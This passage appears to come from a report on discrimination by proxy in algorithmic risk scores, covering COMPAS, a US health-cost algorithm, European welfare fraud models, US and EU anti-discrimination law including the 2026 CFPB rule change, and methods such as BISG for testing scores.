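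In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of these scores, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016, and counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and other minor matters. The resulting sample had 7,214 defendants. ProPublica classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

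| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| New arrests among those marked higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| New arrests among those marked low risk | 35% | 29% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders marked low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be marked higher risk, and among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to be marked low risk. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both races. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica answered that about 60 percent of the people marked higher risk did reoffend, whatever their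 race, but that the errors still affected Black and white defendants unequally.

Northpointe and ProPublica both calculated correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals. COMPAS rated 2,174 Black defendants as higher risk, and 805 of them had no new arrest. Northpointe divided the 805 by all 2,174, which gives an error rate of 37 percent, slightly lower than the 41 percent for white defendants. ProPublica divided the 805 by the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, which gives 45 percent.

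By the formula given earlier, if COMPAS had lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to 23 percent, and the share of Black defendants marked higher-risk who reoffended had stayed the same, it would have identified no more than 38 percent of Black reoffenders. It actually identified 72 percent of them, and 52 percent of white reoffenders.

Different base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates. If white defendants had had the Black base rate and the rest of the formula had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have risen from 23 to 38 percent, about two thirds of the way to the Black rate of 45 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from the score flagging a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

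Like the credit scores that Bakker and colleagues tested, COMPAS was slightly lenient towards Black people on one measure and harsh on another. Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same score. COMPAS looks more suspicious on Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to misses. It wrongly marked 805 Black defendants as higher risk and missed 532 who did reoffend, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 0.8 for white defendants. However, using a single cut-off for both groups can produce such a difference without any bias.

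Both sides also counted arrests, not crimes, so uneven policing may account for part of the difference in base rates.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had dropped recently scored defendants with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also means that ProPublica and Northpointe were both too high in saying that about 60 percent of defendants marked higher-risk reoffended. The false positive rates hardly change. The errors that Northpointe found mattered less. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded that four of 10,985 defendants had overlapping time periods in one data set, and said that removing them would not change the result.

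COMPAS overstated women's risk, as the online lender's model did, but the argument about race drew attention away from this clearer fault. Over two years, 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. Women were also 19 percent more likely than men with similar records to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

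ProPublica could measure these errors but could not trace them to particular questions, because it did not have the formula. The formula's inputs were also disputed. After a journal article said COMPAS had 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) objected that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score.

### A health score that predicted spending

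American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more doctor's appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used, with data from a large teaching hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The data included the patients' scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them and their medical records.

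The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more kidney disease.

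The score did not include race. It predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and did so well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score, which a calibration check against spending would have missed.

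All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the lower spending. The researchers point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as poor transport or a job that leaves no time for appointments, as well as Black patients' lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat them. The data do not separate the effects of these causes.

The researchers trained three models on the same inputs, which excluded race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted, to find out how much that choice mattered. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores under each model.

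| Target | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding the sick patients the programme was meant to help.

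The study's better-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. A model that predicts illness without using race cannot make these swaps, because they depend on each patient's race and actual illness. The 26.7 percent in the table is therefore a better guide to the effect of changing only what the model predicts.

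Doctors decided who joined the programme and could have corrected the score, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level, a difference that could easily be chance. It would have been 26.9 percent if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

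The score's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The maker and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Hospitals across the country were using the original score when the study appeared, and the researchers and the maker hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

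An 84 percent cut in this measure may mean a smaller cut in the real disparity, because the measure counts only conditions that doctors have recorded. Black patients had fewer routine outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) even though they were sicker, so doctors had fewer chances to record their conditions. A count of recorded conditions is a much better target than spending, but it probably still misses more illness among Black patients than among white patients.

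### Rotterdam's fraud score

Health systems use risk scores to allocate help, but welfare offices use them to choose whom to investigate, so a high score is bad for the person who gets it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which came to light in 2019, the authorities had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay large sums. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The authorities had used a machine-learning model, which they later abandoned, to choose some of the parents they investigated. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, it remains unclear how much the model contributed to the affair. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. Income measures poverty directly, and nationality is a close proxy for migration background.

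From 2017, Rotterdam's welfare office used its own model, built with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about a thousand of those with the highest scores. In some investigations officials only checked documents, but in others they visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over small mistakes.

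The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood and caseworkers' notes, some of which described a person's appearance. About twenty inputs concerned language, such as which languages people spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch test required of recipients. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions that corrects the errors of the trees before it. It learned to predict whether past investigators had found violations, which included honest mistakes.

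After more than a year of requests, the city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and the finished model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead, but the chart file accidentally included the data.

Because the journalists had the model, they could change one fact about everyone and see how the results changed. They ran it on two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men. In the same kind of test, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as the same people with good Dutch. These tests show that the model used gender and language skill, which a correlation alone could not show.

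Language served as a proxy for migration background. Nationally, 51 percent of people on municipal welfare have a non-Western background and only 9 percent have another Western background, so few recipients with poor Dutch are likely to come from other Western countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, had concluded that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. The model also included a direct measure of poverty, the number of days a person had been in financial difficulty. People with money problems were more than twice as likely as others to get a high score, although most people need welfare because of money problems.

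These effects added up. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother with several of the high-scoring traits, the model flagged more than a quarter of them, over five times as many as when the records described single Dutch men. Some of the altered records may combine traits that rarely occur together in Rotterdam, so the figure measures how the model treats those traits, not how often it flagged real migrant mothers.

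The model also predicted violations poorly. According to the city's documents, it was 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks found some violation in about 21 percent of recipients, so by a rough calculation about 32 percent of the people the model picked had broken a rule. Its errors probably weren't spread evenly. Age was by far its most important input, and young people scored highest, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The data also combined results from random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more violations than campaigns did, and more of the tips concerned women, the model would have learned to give women higher risk scores.

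Lighthouse Reports could show that the model flagged women more often. But it did not receive the results of past investigations, so it could not show whether women broke the rules more often or whether the model wrongly flagged more of them. Age, language and money problems may each have had some real link to mistakes on forms, particularly as the rules are complicated and in Dutch.

According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes". A Rotterdam alderman had told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The Rainforest Journalism Fund links the decision to outside auditors' findings that some inputs could bias the results and that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm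 had flagged them. Rotterdam later accepted the journalists' main findings. It said that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up, that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background, and that no such model could be completely free of bias. The city was redesigning the system at the time but would not share the details.

Withdrawing a score does not always end its use. The Dutch authorities phased out an older fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities kept using another program with the same scoring formula.

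### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, which Lighthouse Reports described in 2025, flagged new welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 inputs, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and none of them was gender, nationality or another protected characteristic. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can read. They first tested it on real applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

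Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first model by nationality. They have much the same shape as the COMPAS figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags were more often right for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch people were much more likely to be flagged. The city had to choose which row to judge the model by, and it chose the third because unnecessary investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. On this measure, the first model was worse for migrants than the caseworkers it was to replace. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men but, if anything, had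 wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. The model therefore learned a weaker link between investigation and traits that non-Western applicants tended to share. When the city tested the model again, the gap in wrong flags between the two groups had almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, had grown.

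The city then used the model to screen all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer and hardly raised the share that found a problem. Amsterdam shelved the project in November 2023.

The model predicted far too many problems because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause, and three months of applications may be too few to tell a lasting bias from chance. Either way, a correction that works on past cases may not work for new applicants.

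In the pilot, the model failed to meet the one definition of fairness the city had chosen and was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems. Lighthouse Reports presents this outcome mainly as evidence that definitions of fairness conflict. They do conflict, but that doesn't explain why the pilot failed.

### Sweden and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to flag parents who might be cheating on a benefit for looking after sick children. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained an unpublished data set on thousands of applicants, which, unlike the Rotterdam material, included the results of the agency's investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* lists four groups that the model flagged disproportionately: women, people with a foreign background, people with below-median incomes and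 people without a degree. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, members of these groups were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than their counterparts.

That second finding goes beyond Rotterdam's by showing that the system also placed extra suspicion on people who had done nothing wrong. But it uses the same measure as ProPublica, so a higher base rate of mistakes in these groups could produce some of the difference. Computer Weekly reports that Sweden's data protection authority began looking into the system in June 2025, and that the agency running the system suspended it.

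France's system is far larger and still running. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses data on more than 32 million people to produce over 13 million household scores every month. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a low income, unemployment, and receipt of the minimum income or disability benefits all raised a score. La Quadrature du Net is a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring, but no statistical test is needed to see that these inputs identify poor and disabled people almost directly. The claimants also argue, in a brief published by the social workers' association ANAS, that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex, since most single parents are women.

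CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its earlier model for bias. La Quadrature du Net says that an internal study from 2025 found discriminatory effects, and France's public ombudsperson confirmed them in an opinion to the court in October 2025. At the start of 2026 CNAF introduced a new model that leaves out what it calls the most sensitive or contested variables, and on 15 January it released the source code.

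Removing those variables may not be enough. Before the launch, CNAF's ethics committee discussed discriminatory bias in the new model and why some people were over-represented among the high scores (CNAF, 2025). The committee heard that the alternatives were to pick people at random or to justify any targeting very rigorously. By January 2026 the claimants had grown from 15 organisations to 25, and in February La Quadrature du Net (2026) and the others argued in a further brief that the new model also discriminates, both directly and indirectly. They had expected the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to hear the case in the spring.

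### What auditors get to see

To find the cause of a gap, an auditor ideally needs the model, the records it scored and data on what happened to the people afterwards, but few auditors have had all three.

| Audit | Model | Individual records | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Broward County | No | Yes | Yes, new arrests |
| Health score | Its inputs and target | Yes | Yes, illness and spending |
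| Rotterdam | Yes | Yes, by accident | No |
| Amsterdam | Yes | No, only totals by group | Only as totals by group |
| Sweden | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Source code, from January 2026 | No | No |

An auditor who has scores and outcomes but not the model can count errors, as in Broward County and Sweden, but can only guess which inputs cause them. In Rotterdam, journalists had the model and could measure how a single input affected the score, but not how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues had enough information about both the model and the outcomes to find the cause of the errors and test a remedy. They got their data from a hospital that used the score, not from the company that sold it.

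Getting this evidence took years. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its model. Sweden's agency rejected nearly every request for three years, and the journalists went to court twice. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that people Rotterdam had investigated could begin to understand why only because the journalists had persisted for so long. The existing audits are therefore a poor sample of the scores in use. Agencies that have worked on fairness have more reason to open their files, as Amsterdam did, so the unexamined systems may well be worse.

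Amsterdam's arrangement avoids some of the obstacles. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. But they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and they think other public bodies could work the same way.

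Even complete access to a risk score may not be enough to audit it without an independent measure, like the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used. The nearest equivalent for welfare fraud is a check on people chosen at random. Rotterdam had carried out such checks, but it did not tell the journalists which people in its data it had chosen at random.

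## Court cases and rules on discrimination by proxy

An audit can show that a score treats two groups differently, and sometimes why, but that alone does not make the score illegal. American and European law both restrict neutral rules that put a protected group at a disadvantage. During 2025 and 2026, U.S. federal agencies stopped enforcing much of that protection in lending.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

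The American rule against disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, used high school diplomas and aptitude tests to decide who could have its better jobs. In that state, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The company could not show that the requirements were related to the work, and the Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent.

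In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board carried the idea over to lending in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. A claim had three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice of the lender leaves a protected group worse off.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
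3. The claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well.

Suppose a lender rejects everyone who has lived at their current address for less than three years. It approves 54 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.65. Without the address rule, it would approve 60 and 50 percent. The rule therefore accounts for 9 points of the 19-point gap, and a claim against the rule can rely only on those 9. If the lender proves from its own records that recent movers default more often, the claimant could still win by showing that rent payment records predict default equally well and that using them instead would raise the approval rates to 58 and 46 percent.

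In Inclusive Communities, a 2015 case about subsidised housing in Texas, the Supreme Court required claimants to trace a statistical gap to a policy that causes it. This is difficult with scores, since a model may combine hundreds of inputs whose effects overlap. Congress resolved this problem for employment in 1991 by letting claimants challenge a whole selection process if they cannot separate its parts.

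Justification is usually the easiest step for the lender. The official commentary on Regulation B gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which would exclude women and minority applicants at a higher rate than others. It said the requirement would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. A lender can defend an input that predicts default well in much the same way, so a claim against an accurate score tends to depend on whether the lender had a less discriminatory alternative. None of the steps depends on whether the input is a proxy in the narrow sense or only in the broad one.

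### Forbidden to use race, expected to check for it

Regulation B bars lenders from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable in a credit score, and the score may not count age against an elderly applicant. Until July 2026, a lender could also break federal law without knowing it if its score produced an unjustified gap by race.

Lenders dealt with this by keeping race out of the model and having compliance staff estimate it afterwards, with a method such as BISG, to look for gaps between racial groups. The law lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information to test themselves, and in 1996 Congress added incentives for lenders who do so and correct what they find. But these tests can reveal errors that lenders are not allowed to correct in the most direct way. Coots and colleagues audited a lending platform that misjudged women and Black borrowers, and the most direct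 correction was to add gender and race to the model.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that ended the effects test, the CFPB argues that a lender that picks policies by their racial results is deciding on the basis of race, which the Act was meant to prevent. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no examples of this, and that credit is not like university admissions, where one person's place is another's rejection. The second objection is stronger for some remedies than for others. A lender that adds rent records can approve more people without refusing anyone, but one that changes the weights in a score will usually lower some people's scores as it raises others'.

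Some industry groups that supported the change asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may keep estimating race to check themselves, because other laws would require it. The bureau declined, saying that such guidance was too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws.

### What has counted as a proxy

Correlation with a protected characteristic is not enough to prove disparate treatment, because the employer's reason matters more than the strength of the correlation. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), a company had dismissed a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have earned a pension. The Supreme Court held that dismissing him to save on his pension was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different things even though they tend to go together. The Court left open whether it would be age discrimination to target employees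 close to a pension because they are likely to be old.

Disparate impact claims have challenged scoring inputs that nobody chose for their link to race. SafeRent sells landlords a score for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a long record of paying rent on time and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of the rent, but a landlord turned her down for a flat because of her score. She and other applicants sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring the voucher, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic tenants most. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim go ahead.

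SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score. Part of the complaint was that the score did not account for housing vouchers. A landlord who will receive most of the rent from a public agency has less reason to care about a tenant's old credit card debt, so the score may have measured the wrong risk.

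In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which led to fewer approvals and worse loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also said that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations.

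A college's default rate probably helps predict whether its graduates repay. But it lowers an applicant's score because of what former students did, much as a score based on friends penalizes people for what their friends did. Like a college's name, it can also be a proxy for race. Neither settlement produced a ruling on whether the score was discriminatory, so they are better evidence of what companies will pay to avoid a trial than of what a court would decide.

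### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use disparate impact as little as possible. The CFPB proposed to remove it from Regulation B that November. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but the bureau adopted it unchanged in April 2026. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

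| | Before | From 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral practices with unequal effects | Could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate | Lawful unless the lender designs or applies them as proxies in order to favour or harm a group |
| Discouraging people from applying | Official commentary covered acts and practices as well as statements | Covers only words and images directed at applicants, where the lender knows or should know that they suggest refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic |
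| Special credit programmes for groups that lenders underserve | Companies could limit a programme to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex | Companies may not use race, colour, national origin or sex, and need evidence for each borrower to use any other protected characteristic |

The first change matters most for scores. Prince and Schwarcz were mainly concerned about programs that find substitutes for race on their own because race helps to predict the outcome. The new rule allows such substitution because nobody intended it. A lender that deliberately picks postcodes to keep out Black applicants still breaks the law. A lender that picks an input to help them apparently breaks it too, because the rule forbids using proxies to favor a group as well as to harm it.

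The narrower ban on discouragement affects people who never receive a score. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) notes that the old ban stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against many companies that are not banks, also gave up disparate impact claims on 7 August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The commission argued that such claims exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Later that month, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to set up special credit programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

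Lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and rentals, and under many states' own laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them not to drop their disparate impact checks altogether. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, published their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which maintains that unjustified disparate impact remains illegal and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. A borrower's protection now depends much more on where they live and what they are borrowing for. Someone refused a car loan has less federal protection than someone refused a mortgage by the same bank.

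### The dispute over the wording of the Act

The CFPB says it had no choice, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and in Inclusive Communities the Supreme Court read those words as covering the consequences of an action. The credit law only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board relied on congressional committee reports to conclude that the law covered disparate impact, but the bureau considers those reports too weak a basis for adding something the text leaves out.

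Critics answer that Congress wrote the credit law soon after Griggs and knew what "discriminate" had come to mean. A 1976 Senate report invited courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices, using Griggs as a guide. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The law also makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that this wording may refer to degrees of intent.

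The weakest point in the bureau's argument concerns another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one on home loans. That section also forbids lenders to discriminate because of race and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The bureau points out that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if neutral practices could never break the law. The credit law has no such exemption. But the bureau concedes that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it wrote the section.

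The bureau also fears that disparate-impact liability deters lenders from trying new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people. Opponents say this liability is needed most for automated models, because intent is so hard to prove. The bureau answers that Congress made that choice, which returns the dispute to the text of the law.

Courts will settle this, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that the first, in Washington, D.C., asks the court to strike the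 rule down. Both sides can cite lower-court rulings. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have held that the credit law covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding, but none analysed the wording closely.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin or sex at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This defence is weaker if the company could achieve the same aim in a fairer way, as in the third step of the American test.

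In Bulgaria, an electricity company placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had done it because of ethnicity, and could otherwise be indirect discrimination. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court held that she could still claim. Her position was like that of the majority customer in the earlier postcode example, who gets a worse score because of the neighbours in the eastern district.

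The Court took a narrower view of discrimination two years later in a case about Jyske Finans, a Danish lender that asked car-loan applicants for extra identity documents if they were born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. A Danish citizen born in Bosnia complained. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and it found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A statistician would call country of birth a strong proxy for ethnicity, so the legal idea of a proxy is narrower than the statistical one.

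Cases about credit scores are rarer. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for an online purchase. His score was based on his sex, first language, age and place of residence instead of his own payment record, and he would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop scoring people this way, under threat of a €100,000 fine.

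### Europe's rules on scoring

European data protection law gives people rights over a score whether or not it discriminates. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and where it allows them, people can usually ask for a human review. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that its scores were not decisions because banks decided whether to lend.

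The ruling closes a gap in which the bank could not explain the score and the bureau denied having decided anything. In February 2025 the Court also ruled, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result. Such an explanation could help someone notice a suspicious input, but one person's file can't show a disparity between groups.

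The EU's AI Act addresses discrimination against groups more directly. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Companies that build these systems must examine their data for bias, and some organisations that use them must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which eases a problem similar to the one American lenders face. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

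The EU AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and governments since 2 February 2025. The ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal traits over time, but only if the scores lead to harmful treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to harmful treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. An ordinary credit score based on repayment records falls outside the ban.

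### Wealth, apartment numbers and friends

Most of these rules still depend on a list of protected characteristics. In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Dutch car insurers who charged more if a customer's apartment number included a letter. An online shop could also raise its prices for people whose web browser suggests they pay little attention to cost. If such a trait is not correlated with ethnicity, sex or another listed characteristic, the people charged more have no discrimination claim, however arbitrary the distinction.

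Anti-discrimination laws rarely list wealth as a protected characteristic. EU directives do not include it, and the US Supreme Court held in 1973 that the Constitution gives poor people as a group no special protection against unequal treatment by the state. A poor applicant therefore usually needs to show that a rule also falls more heavily on a protected group, as the SafeRent tenants argued. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds, which includes property and ends with "other status". It could help people singled out by a welfare office for being poor, but it binds governments and offers little direct protection against a private lender. An open list also leaves companies less certain about what they may do.

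An EU consumer law directive gives social ties some protection. From 20 November 2026, lenders may not use social networks as a source when they check whether a consumer can afford a loan. The United States has no general equivalent.

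## How to test a scoring system for discrimination by proxy

Tests for discrimination by proxy measure the gap between groups that a disparate impact claim needs, and provide the evidence about risk that a lender needs for its defence. A tester chooses the decision and the people to examine, finds out or estimates each person's group, measures the gap in outcomes, then the score's errors, and finally looks for the inputs responsible. A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones.

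### The decision and the people it affects

A lender can use one credit score to decide, for example, whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate, and may treat two groups alike in one of these decisions but differently in another. Many lenders also add their own rules, so the tester has to decide whether to examine the score or the final decisions.

The choice of people to test matters as much. Black Americans' credit scores average 98 points lower than white Americans', but Bakker and colleagues cite studies of mortgage data that found gaps of only 10 to 60 points. The gaps are smaller because people with poor scores are less likely to apply for a mortgage. A test of one lender's decisions should normally cover everyone who applied, including those refused, although it will miss people who never applied because the lender did not advertise to them. A test of a bureau score, which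 many kinds of lender use, should cover everyone with a credit file.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but most other American lenders have to estimate it. They usually use BISG, which starts from the racial make-up of everyone with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for the applicant's neighbourhood. For each group, the calculation is

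weight = group's share of people with the surname × group's share of the neighbourhood ÷ group's share of the country

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. The figures below are invented.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the neighbourhood | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the country | 12% | 60% | 28% |
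| Weight | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Estimated probability | 89% | 7% | 3% |

The surname alone gives a 40 percent chance that the applicant is Black, and the address raises it to 89 percent. If the same person lived in a neighbourhood that was 3 percent Black and 85 percent white, the estimate would be 12 percent.

Multiplying the two sources of information in this way assumes that, within each racial group, people with a given surname are spread across neighbourhoods like everyone else in the group. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman analysed the error this assumption causes and proposed using state voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place.

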